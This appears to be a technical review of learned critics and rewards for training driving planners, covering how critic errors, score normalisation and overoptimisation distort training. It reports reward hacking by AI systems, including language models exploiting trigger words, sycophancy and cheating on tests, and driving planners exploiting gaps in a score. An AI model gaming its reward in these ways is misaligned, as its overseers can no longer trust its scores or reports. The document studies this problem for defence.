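*Distillation* trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or program. *Hydra-MDP* uses it to train a model to predict the rule-based scores of a fixed set of trajectories. The scores affect only which trajectory the planner selects, not the trajectories themselves.

In *DriveZero*, the reward affects the camera-based planner in two ways. First, DriveRL, which has access to the exact positions of everything in the scene, drives for four seconds from each recorded moment. The planner proposes 64 trajectories from the camera images, and training moves only the closest one towards DriveRL's path, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. Second, a scoring head learns to predict the rule scores of all 64 trajectories, and the planner follows the one with the highest predicted score. The scoring loss cannot change the proposals.

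Replacing human drives with DriveRL's lowered PDMS slightly, from 93.92 to 93.61. Giving DriveRL other destinations in the same scene raised the score to 94.41. A recording cannot supply these extra examples because the human driver went to only one place.

The planner in *DriveZero* never drives in a simulator while it learns. The pixel-based planner in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) drives in a simplified simulator and learns from a teacher trained with PPO, which can show it how to recover from its own errors. DriveZero still scored higher on the two-stage EPDMS benchmark, 51.5 to 50.1, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell from these scores which kind of distillation is better.

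### DriveReward as a training reward

The experiments by Chen and colleagues compare a learned critic with the rules it imitates. They do not name the reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the PDMS results on NAVSIM, where the combined reward adds DriveReward's predictions for legality and command following to the rule score:

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Learned reward | Rule reward | Combined reward |
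|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 2 billion parameters | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 89.1 | 90.7 | – | – |
| AdaThinkDrive, 8 billion | – | – | 89.3 | 89.9 |

The total scores don't show the trade-off between progress and safety. With the rule reward, the smallest policy's progress rose from 74.9 to 80.3, but its collision score fell from 97.5 to 96.9 and its time-to-collision score from 93.0 to 91.5. A rare extra collision lowers the average reward much less than faster progress in nearly every scene raises it. The learned reward left the collision score at 97.5 but raised progress only to 76.6. With the combined reward, the collision score was 97.4 and progress was 0.8 points lower than with the rule reward.

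The combined reward is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) / 16

where CF is command following and LG is legality. Legality is not a gate here, so running a red light costs at most 2/16 of the score, the same as losing 40% of the achievable progress.

The closed-loop results on Bench2Drive show a different trade:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter policy | Driving score | Efficiency | Comfort |
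|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.2 | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| Rule reward | 55.0 | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| Combined reward | 57.1 | 128.3 | 11.4 |

The comfort score fell as the driving score rose. Bench2Drive's comfort score measures smoothness by checking whether acceleration, jerk and turning motion stay within set limits. A stationary car passes these checks easily, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the score correlated closely with time spent stationary across models, so less stopping could explain part of the fall. But efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, hardly changed with either the learned or the rule reward, so there may be another cause.

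The reward is one possible explanation. Comfort in PDMS is pass or fail, and on NAVSIM these policies scored close to 100 on it both before and after training. If every plan passes, a smoother one gets no higher comfort score. PDMS also scores each plan separately, so it doesn't measure the jerk that can occur in closed loop when the car replans and the new plan differs from the last.

### Choosing a plan at run time

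A critic can also improve driving without changing the policy. In *best-of-N selection*, the policy produces N candidates and the car follows the one with the highest score. *DriveZero* uses a version of this called value-guided search, which selects single actions and looks one second ahead. It raised DriveRL's nuPlan average by 0.11 points with 8 candidates and by 0.56 points with 64.

DriveReward gained only 0.2 PDMS points when it was used to choose among AdaThinkDrive's plans, while a perfect selector would have gained 2.7. Yet the same critic, used as a reward in training, added 1.2 to 1.6 points on NAVSIM and 11 points to the driving score on Bench2Drive.

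The most likely explanation is that training averages over many judgements. Suppose the critic gets one collision verdict in five wrong, at random. A safe plan then passes 80% of the time and a colliding plan 20%, so over thousands of samples safe plans clearly score higher on average. The policy can combine this evidence across scenes because it uses the same network in all of them. Averaging only helps with random errors, not with mistakes the critic makes in every similar scene.

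A selector must act on a single verdict for each plan. AdaThinkDrive's collision score was 98.4, so roughly 16 of its plans in 1,000 collide. If DriveReward misjudged one in five safe plans and one in five colliding plans, it would catch about 13 of those 16 but also flag about 197 safe plans, so about 94% of its warnings would be false. Choosing the highest-scoring plan also favours plans that the critic has overrated, including colliding plans that it wrongly passes.

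Selection is also limited to the available plans, while training can make good plans more common. A strong starting policy does not by itself explain the small gain from selection, since DiffusionDriveV2 started at 89.1 and still gained 1.6 points when trained with DriveReward.

Learned selectors can do much better when the candidates differ more. The GTRS scorer, for example, raised EPDMS by 11 points over random choice among its generated plans. Many of those plans were evidently poor, so even an imperfect scorer could help by rejecting some of them.

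## How errors in the critic enter training

Training can average out a critic's random mistakes, as it probably did with DriveReward's, but other mistakes remain, and some grow during training. Most measurements of this come from language models, because researchers can check the critic against the answer key to a mathematics problem throughout training. The same formulas apply to driving, but the effects may differ in size.

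### Random errors

Take a critic that passes or fails each plan. Let a be the share of bad plans that it passes and b the share of good plans that it fails. Good plans then earn an average reward of 1 − b and bad plans earn a, so the difference is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a perfect critic's average score is 1 for good plans and 0 for bad ones, a difference of 1. If the critic fails 20% of good plans and passes 10% of bad ones, the averages are 0.8 and 0.1, and the difference falls to 0.7. Training still favours good plans, but the signal is weaker. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the verdicts carry no information about which plans are good. If they add up to more than 100%, training favours bad plans.

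A frozen critic gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same plan, so "random" here means unrelated to anything the policy can control.

Errors in several gates compound. Suppose a critic gets collisions and road edges wrong at random, each 20% of the time, which is roughly DriveReward's error rate. It then passes 64% of plans that are good on both counts and 16% of plans that fail one, a difference of 48 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect critic.

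GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, which errors also change. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of good and bad plans becomes (1 − a − b)/σ. When a critic passes 10% of bad plans and fails 20% of good ones, the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.4 if half the plans are good. If 95% are good, which is closer to a competent driving policy, it falls from 4.6 to 1.7, and most of the plans the critic fails are actually good.

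Rad and colleagues used a simplified model of GRPO to predict that random errors slow learning but do not change where it ends, as long as a + b is below 1. They tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training a language model to write Python. As predicted, performance rose when a + b was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

The prediction about the final result has held up less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models. In the Python experiments, when 1 − a − b was 0.3, the final score was 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. In other experiments, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed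 when just 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts that it would only learn more slowly.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward with

(reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

which averages 1 for good plans and 0 for bad ones. GRPO's own scaling would cancel this, so the correction has to come after it. The cost is a labelled sample from which to estimate a and b, and noisier updates when 1 − a − b is small. With real checkers, corrections of this general kind gained language models 1.2 to 2.8 points in one set of experiments. They also assume that the error rates are the same for all good plans and for all bad ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a correction failed even with the true rates, because the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes.

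### Errors tied to a behaviour

Now suppose that the critic adds e to the score of every plan that shows some behaviour. The average difference between plans with the behaviour and plans without it is then

true difference + e

and no number of samples removes the e. At the parked van, say that passing with room to spare is worth 0.90 and creeping past is worth 0.80. A critic that mistakes slowness for caution and adds 0.15 scores the creeping plan 0.95. Scoring thousands of such plans only confirms the wrong order, and the policy learns to creep. If e were 0.05 instead, the better plan would still win, but by half the proper margin.

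Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced such errors on purpose. They trained language models on long sums, with a checker that accepted any answer that was correct or contained a chosen word. With a correct checker, one model reached about 86% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%, because the model could get full reward by opening with the word, whether or not it did the sum correctly. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%, as the model learned to write out a program and invent its output.

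To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the outputs containing it. Triggers associated with better answers led to a plateau, while those associated with worse answers led to collapse if they were common from the start. If they were rare, they tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

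A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true value, and another accepted only those on one side. The second made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, apparently because it steadily pushed the model towards over- or underestimating. A driving critic that overlooks small encroachments on the kerb but not on the opposite lane marking would make the same kind of one-sided error.

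Not every consistent error leads to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained language models on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The models did not learn to produce more of these wrong programs, and their results on separate tests stayed within a margin set in advance. Yet nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that could have been identified by inspecting the tests. The average over all tasks hid this concentration, and a driving critic's average accuracy could likewise hide one type of junction where the critic is usually wrong.

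When a critic wrongly rejects a behaviour, it pushes the policy towards a substitute. Egashira and colleagues had a checker reject every answer written in English, and a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving, because the sums can be done in any language. When a lorry blocks the lane, a driving policy may have no equally good alternative to leaving the lane. If the critic rejects every plan that does so, the policy may learn to wait behind the lorry.

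Occasional checks by a more reliable judge can help. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth training step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The models mostly kept using the trigger word but combined it with correct sums. In driving, the reliable judge might be a person or a more detailed simulation, and consulting either at half of the training steps would be very expensive.

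Mixing rule-based scores with learned ones takes less work where annotations exist. If half the reward comes from rules that score both van plans correctly, the undeserved bonus for creeping falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and the creeping plan scores 0.875, once again below the other plan's 0.90. An equal mix also brings in half of any error in the rules, and mixing helps little if the critic learned its mistake from those same rules. For collisions, multiplying by a rule-based gate makes more sense than averaging because a high learned score then cannot compensate for a crash, though the gate still depends on correct bounding boxes.

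### Small differences, large updates

Suppose four plans score 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.90. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so GRPO assigns advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the plans are equally good and their scores differ only because of critic errors of about 0.01, the whole update is noise. Those errors then move the policy almost as much as hitting the van did in the earlier example.

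To see the general case, write each score as a true value f plus an error ε. The advantage is

((f + ε) − mean) / √(Var(f) + Var(ε))

if the two are unrelated. When the true values barely differ, the errors supply nearly all of both the numerator and the denominator, and making the errors smaller does not make the advantages smaller. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026), also on language models, derives a lower limit on the noise in each scene's or question's update, which grows in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards.

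Some programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model trained with this formula, uses 0.00000001, which changes nothing in the example above.

Training can go wrong this way even when the critic's scores are correct. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner on nuPlan with rule-based rewards. After imitation training, nearly 80% of the planner's groups of sampled trajectories contained no safety violation, so the scores within those groups differed only in comfort and similar details. GRPO gave these details about as much weight as the rare collisions. The progress score rose from 91.6 to 94.1, but the collision score worsened from 94.8 to 93.9, even though a collision set the reward to zero.

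Tang and colleagues then divided by a fixed constant instead of each group's spread. The collision score rose to 97.3, but progress ended at 91.9, barely better than before reinforcement learning, because small improvements now produced small updates.

By contrast, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, call dividing by the group's spread vital. They rewarded a driving model for staying close to the recorded human trajectory, and wanted both 0.1 m differences in easy scenes and 10 m differences in hard ones to count. The two results are compatible because the rewards differ. Distance from a recording is calculated exactly, so even a small difference in reward reflects a real difference in distance. In Tang and colleagues' reward, some differences matter far more than others. A learned critic has that problem and also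 gives inaccurate scores, so the division is riskier for it.

There are intermediate options. *DriveWLA* (2026) normalises each driving sub-score separately, then shrinks the update when the total scores in a group barely differ. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on language models that recommend items, considers dividing by the spread of rewards across a whole batch. If a reward is the average of 40 people's choices, scaling within each group can, in the worst case, give one person's vote as much weight as all 40. Within-group scaling still helped one of the smaller models in that paper's experiments. Its final method avoids the problem by using a reward of 0 or 1 instead of an average. Each of these methods adds a setting for the developer to tune, and can give too little weight to a scene in which small differences matter.

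### Choosing the highest score

A critic whose errors average zero still overrates the plan it ranks highest, because a plan often comes first partly through a lucky error. Suppose that true values and errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated. If a plan's score is s and the average is m, its expected true value is

m + (s − m) × Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(ε))

With equal variances, half of the apparent superiority is error. The table assumes an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both the true values and the errors:

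| Candidates | Average score of the chosen plan | Its average true value | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.036 |
| 16 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.062 |
| 64 | 0.966 | 0.883 | 0.083 |

More candidates still give better plans here, but less of the improvement in the score is real.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a crash that the critic gives a perfect score. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one such crash is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 0.4% for 4 candidates, 6% for 64, and nearly 100% for 8,192, the size of the vocabulary in *Hydra-MDP*. Neighbouring trajectories tend to share errors, so real errors are not independent, but a wider search still has more chances to find one.

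Zhu and colleagues describe a driving planner called TOAD that searches widely. It starts from 64 proposals and 64 random variations, then runs ten rounds of search with 64 samples each. It ranks candidates by predicted sub-scores and includes an anchoring penalty that discourages the search from straying. The penalty makes the search less likely to find a badly overrated plan, but also less likely to find a good plan that the planner did not propose.

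Another remedy is to train several critics and treat large differences between their scores as a warning. Suppose that three critics score one plan 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89, and another 0.99, 0.97 and 0.83. The second plan has the higher average, but a pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score picks the first. Using three critics takes three times the computation of using one. The pessimistic rule also penalises sensible but unusual plans, since the critics' scores differ on those too.

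An ensemble cannot remove errors that its members share. If K critics have errors with the same variance and a correlation of c between any two of them, the variance of their average error is

Var(ε) × (c + (1 − c)/K)

so adding critics never brings it below c times the original. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. In this formula that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Driving critics trained on the same rule labels may well be just as similar.

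### Optimising a score too far

Reinforcement learning, like selection, favours high scores, and it can continue for thousands of steps. *Goodhart's law* is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judgement, they used a fixed "gold" reward model to label the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised a policy against the proxy and tracked how the gold model scored it.

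The amount of optimisation in these experiments is the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the original one. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original policies give an output. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and is back where it started when d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. All this time the proxy's score can keep rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot see the peak.

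Preference training without a reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted results from DPO-family methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a law that also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and found that it closely fitted language-model experiments.

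*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper represents each policy as a point, based on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction of movement. If the directions for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction and move along that face, which can lower the true reward.

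A rough driving analogy is a reward that overvalues progress. A hesitant policy can at first make more progress by no longer stopping needlessly, which doesn't make it less safe. After that, it can make more progress only by leaving smaller gaps to other cars.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 cases in small artificial environments, such as grids and random mazes of states, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They also derived a rule for when to stop training if the true reward and the proxy are at most an angle θ apart. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the steepest gain possible, which is half the steepest gain when θ is 30°. The rule prevented the fall in every run, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper limit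 on θ, and estimating one for a driving critic requires some independent way to judge driving.

### Plans the critic has not seen

Training changes which plans the critic has to score. Its average error is

Σ π(plan) × error(plan)

so the average can grow even if the critic itself stays the same. Suppose that it overrates one type of swerve by 0.5, and that the original policy swerves this way in 0.1% of its plans. The swerve adds only 0.0005 to the average error, and a test on 1,000 plans would include about one example. If training raises its share to 13%, it adds 0.065.

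Gupta and Joshi report changes of this kind in language models. One checker caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In a training run that graded answers against the policy's own majority answer, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the average reward rose. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rewards from models that score each step of a mathematical argument. The policies reached scores above 0.9 while solving under 4% of the problems, and about 43% of the gain in reward came from style alone. Driving scorers may have the same weakness, since those that Rao and colleagues tested chose less well among kinds of trajectory they had not trained on.

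The usual remedy is to subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy close to the original. The best policy for this combined objective has a simple form:

π(plan) ∝ π₀(plan) × e^(score/β)

If all other plans in the swerve example have equal scores, the swerve's share grows from 0.1% to 96% with β = 0.05, to 13% with β = 0.1, and to only 0.27% with β = 0.5. But the formula uses the critic's score, not the plan's true value, so the penalty also holds back good new behaviour. A manoeuvre that is truly worth 0.1 more than the others and starts at 1% would reach 7% with β = 0.05 and 1.2% with β = 0.5.

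Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the original policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their experiments, training with the penalty did not produce a measurably better policy than training without it and stopping at the same distance. The penalty can still be useful when nobody can tell where to stop.

A comparison of several remedies comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained language models against flawed reward models in separate experiments, two of which appear below. In one, the policy could earn reward by *sycophancy*, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. In the other, it could cheat on programming tests. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

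| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on tests | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor lowers suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

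The KL penalty and the ensemble each reduced exploitation but lowered helpfulness by 9 to 12 points. Retraining the reward model reduced both kinds of exploitation more. Beigi and colleagues trained a separate policy to find outputs that the reward model overrated, then added those outputs to the reward model's training data. Their method uses the same search to train an auditor, a small network that takes the reward model's internal features as input and lowers the reward when an output looks like an exploit. The auditor did best of the four remedies on every measure in the table, but it requires an extra adversarial training stage and access to the reward model's internals.

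Relabelling new outputs addresses the cause most directly, because the critic learns about the plans that the policy now produces. But somebody has to keep supplying correct labels, either by running the new plans through an annotated simulation or, when no rule applies, by asking people to judge them. Even then, relabelling fixes only the exploits found so far. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge whose developers retrained it on short strings that had fooled it. False positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search found strings that still fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

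### Errors that accumulate over a drive

In closed loop, the critic scores every step and the policy maximises the discounted sum. If each reward is too high by e, the estimated long-run value is too high by

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1. With γ = 0.999, it adds up to 10.

A constant error in the critic's score for each step can change which policy looks best when drives differ in length, but not when they are equally long. Suppose that a crash ends the run, as serious events do in *DriveZero*, and that the critic scores every step 0.01 too low. With γ = 0.99, this error lowers the discounted return of driving on indefinitely by 1 point. If the crash penalty is 0.8, an immediate crash can then look better than continuing. Scoring every step too high instead favours staying in the simulation, even if the car makes little progress.

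The error usually varies between situations. If it never exceeds e in either direction, each policy's value is off by at most e/(1 − γ). The policy that looks best can then be worse than the best available one by up to twice that amount, because the critic may overrate the policy that looks best and underrate the one that is best.

A smaller γ limits the build-up, and Karwowski and colleagues found that short-sighted training made the fall in true reward less severe in their artificial environments. But a smaller γ also gives less weight to later events. At ten steps a second, a collision five seconds away counts for 61% of its full weight with γ = 0.99 and 0.5% with γ = 0.9. Training with the lower value therefore gives a policy almost no incentive to brake early for a queue.

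PPO adds the errors of the value function. Let u be its error in the current situation and u′ its error in the next one. The error in the advantage of an action is then

e + γu′ − u

All actions available in a situation share the same u, so u mostly adds noise over many samples. The term with u′ can change which action looks best, because different actions lead to different situations. In the earlier example of the car approaching a queue, braking had an advantage of about 0.05. If the value function underrates the situation after braking by 0.06, the advantage becomes slightly negative and training discourages braking.

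Adding up n received rewards before using the value function's estimate reduces the weight of u′ from γ to γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, the weight falls to 0.37. The longer sum also includes more chance events, such as what other drivers happened to do, so the policy needs more simulated driving to learn the same thing. Using more rewards does not remove e, because each reward still comes from the critic.

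## What happens to driving when planners are optimised for the score

The most detailed study of how optimising a score changes driving is by Zhu and colleagues, from the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs. They compared published planners before and after their developers optimised them for a driving score, running both versions of each planner on the same scenes. They measured the score and behaviour that the score might miss.

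Scoring can be divided into four stages. *Execution* turns the requested plan into motion, which NAVSIM does with a tracking controller and a simplified car model. *Measurement* extracts quantities such as acceleration from that motion. The *sub-score* step converts each quantity into a number between 0 and 1, often by comparing it with a limit. *Aggregation* combines the sub-scores into a total. A difference between two plans can be lost at any of these stages, and optimising for the score then does not favour the better plan.

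### Seven planners before and after

ReCogDrive, which comes in two sizes, combines a VLM with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory in small steps. For ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and a planner called NoRD, the comparison is between the planner after imitation learning and the same planner after subsequent reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive's reward weighted progress more heavily and added a bonus for staying near the recorded drive. For DiffusionDrive, the comparison is between the original release and its successor, which added reinforcement learning. For GTRS-Dense, the first version imitates an expert and the second predicts rule scores. TOAD leaves the network unchanged and searches for better trajectories while driving.

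These are the results on NAVSIM's main test scenes, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Driving direction | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
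| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.876 → 0.879 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.893 → 0.890 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

*Heading jitter* adds up how much the plan's rate of turning changes from one half-second segment to the next. It is close to zero for a steady curve and high for a zigzag.

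PDMS rose in every row, although TOAD's small gain could be due to chance. For ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive, jitter more than doubled and the car stayed on the correct side of the road slightly less often. The EPDMS column shows the same plans scored with the broader formula. By that measure, ReCogDrive kept about half of its improvement and DiffusionDrive almost none, mainly because its plans followed less smoothly from the car's earlier motion. NoRD improved on every measure in the table.

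### Driving on the wrong side costs nothing

PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this by taking plans that follow the lane and shifting them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m, keeping the speeds the same. They kept the 42 pairs in which both plans hit nothing, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress and had identical scores for comfort and time to collision. The shifted plans drove 8.80 m against the traffic on average, but the mean difference in PDMS within pairs was only about 0.00002. Giving direction a weight of 2 in the formula would have lowered the wrong-way plans' scores by 0.157 on average, and making it a gate would have lowered them by 0.797.

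The test shows that a planner could drive on the wrong side without penalty, and the table shows how much planners' direction compliance actually changed. The smaller ReCogDrive lost 0.013 in direction compliance while its PDMS rose. That loss is equivalent to about one more scene in 75 going from full marks to zero, which is a small decline, but driving in the correct direction matters a great deal.

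TOAD shows the pressure more directly because its network stays fixed and only the search changes. On a harder set of scenes, Zhu and colleagues followed the candidate with the highest predicted score. After one round of search, its actual PDMS had risen by 0.008, but its direction compliance had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91 and its EPDMS from 0.809 to 0.795. Compliance rose slightly with another version of TOAD that searches for a high EPDMS, which, unlike PDMS, includes direction.

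### A comfort test that almost everything passes

PDMS scores comfort only as pass or fail. In 291,504 evaluations on NAVSIM scenes, planners failed the comfort test 410 times, or 0.14%. One of the test's six checks can never fail, because the simplified car model always gives a sideways acceleration of zero. In the DiffusionDrive and human plans that Zhu and colleagues examined, the motion closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit. A planner could therefore drive much more roughly before losing any points.

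This produces many ties. The newer DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidates for each scene. In 274 of 450 hard scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 sharing the top score. Heading jitter among the tied candidates typically ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, so the score did not separate smooth plans from erratic ones.

Plan-R1, the nuPlan planner that Tang and colleagues trained, drove less smoothly after reinforcement learning. With replayed traffic, the training raised its closed-loop score from 0.855 to 0.889, but the average peak in forward jerk also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. The comfort score barely moved. With reactive traffic, the peak rose from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³. Both increases leave jerk far below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³, so passengers might not notice. Scoring comfort with pass marks can therefore hide a change in how a planner drives,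 although these results don't show that this change did any harm.

Zhu and colleagues tested three versions of a graded comfort score as a possible fix. On the same plans, the newer DiffusionDrive kept between 65% and 98% of its lead over the old one. All three versions graded the motion after the tracking controller had smoothed it.

### What the tracking controller removes

After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive planned much harsher motion. The average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². PDMS scores the motion of the simulated car, whose average peak acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

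To test how much the score depends on a plan's shape, Zhu and colleagues edited plans and rescored them. They smoothed the newer DiffusionDrive's plans by replacing each point, except the first and last, with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70–74% of the heading jitter and changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. For Qwen-Drive, they evened out the speeds without changing the path. This reduced the largest change in speed from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² and changed PDMS by 0.0002. In one scene, a visibly zigzagging plan from the newer DiffusionDrive scored 0.979, while the human drive scored 0.878.

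A jagged plan does no harm if a controller always smooths it in the same way. It may cause trouble when the car replans, because each new plan depends on the position and speed the car reached under the last one.

In a first check on the official two-stage EPDMS test, which uses synthetic starting positions and compares consecutive plans, both ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive lost their gains. Their scores changed by −0.008, −0.008 and +0.003, all of which could be chance, while NoRD's rose by 0.079. On the synthetic scenes, the three models' pass rates for consistency between consecutive plans fell from 65–69% to 15–35%.

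### The gain reverses in closed loop

WorldEngine is a simulator that generates camera images from wherever the car ends up. Zhu and colleagues ran each planner in it for four seconds, on 288 difficult scenes with replayed traffic. Each run goes as follows:

1. The planner receives images, the car's speed and its recent motion, and requests a plan.
2. The execution interface moves the car half a second forward. One interface uses NAVSIM's tracking controller and car model. The other, *playback*, places the car exactly where the plan says it should be and takes its speed from the plan.
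3. The simulator generates new images and returns them with the new speed.
4. The planner makes a new plan, which replaces the old one. A run has eight such cycles.

The very first plan is identical under both interfaces, so any difference comes from execution and what follows it. These are the average PDMS results, with changes computed before rounding:

| Planner | With controller | Change | With playback | Change |
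|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive much safer with the controller, reducing the number of scenes in which it left the road from 66 to 27. But with playback, reinforcement learning increased that number from 26 to 111.

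Qwen-Drive's speed helps to explain this. Under playback, the change in speed from one cycle to the next is the sum of two parts:

change in speed = (change that the old plan intended) + (new plan's speed − old plan's speed, for the same moment)

Suppose the car is travelling at 6 m/s and the old plan would slow it to 5.8 m/s over the next half second. The new plan has it reach 8 m/s by then instead. The car speeds up by 2 m/s, of which the old plan contributes −0.2 m/s and the revision +2.2 m/s. The new plan may also include braking later, but another plan will replace it before the car gets that far.

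In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead. Yet all seven revisions raised the planned speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene for the imitation version. At one junction, the optimised planner accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road, while the imitation version stopped and later continued towards it at a modest speed. Upward revisions averaged 2.17 m/s with playback and 0.58 m/s with the controller.

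ReCogDrive failed differently. After reinforcement learning, 36.2% of the smaller model's plans in the earlier playback runs had the car move forward and then backward within the first second, up from 17.9%.

### What the reversal does and does not prove about cause

Only the interface changed between the two sets of runs, so it must account for the reversal. But this does not show which feature of the plans made the driving worse. The natural explanation is that reinforcement learning filled the plans with sudden movements, which the controller filtered out and playback reproduced. Zhu and colleagues consider this possible but have not isolated the effect. Qwen-Drive does not fit this explanation well, since its simulated car followed its plans more closely after reinforcement learning than before.

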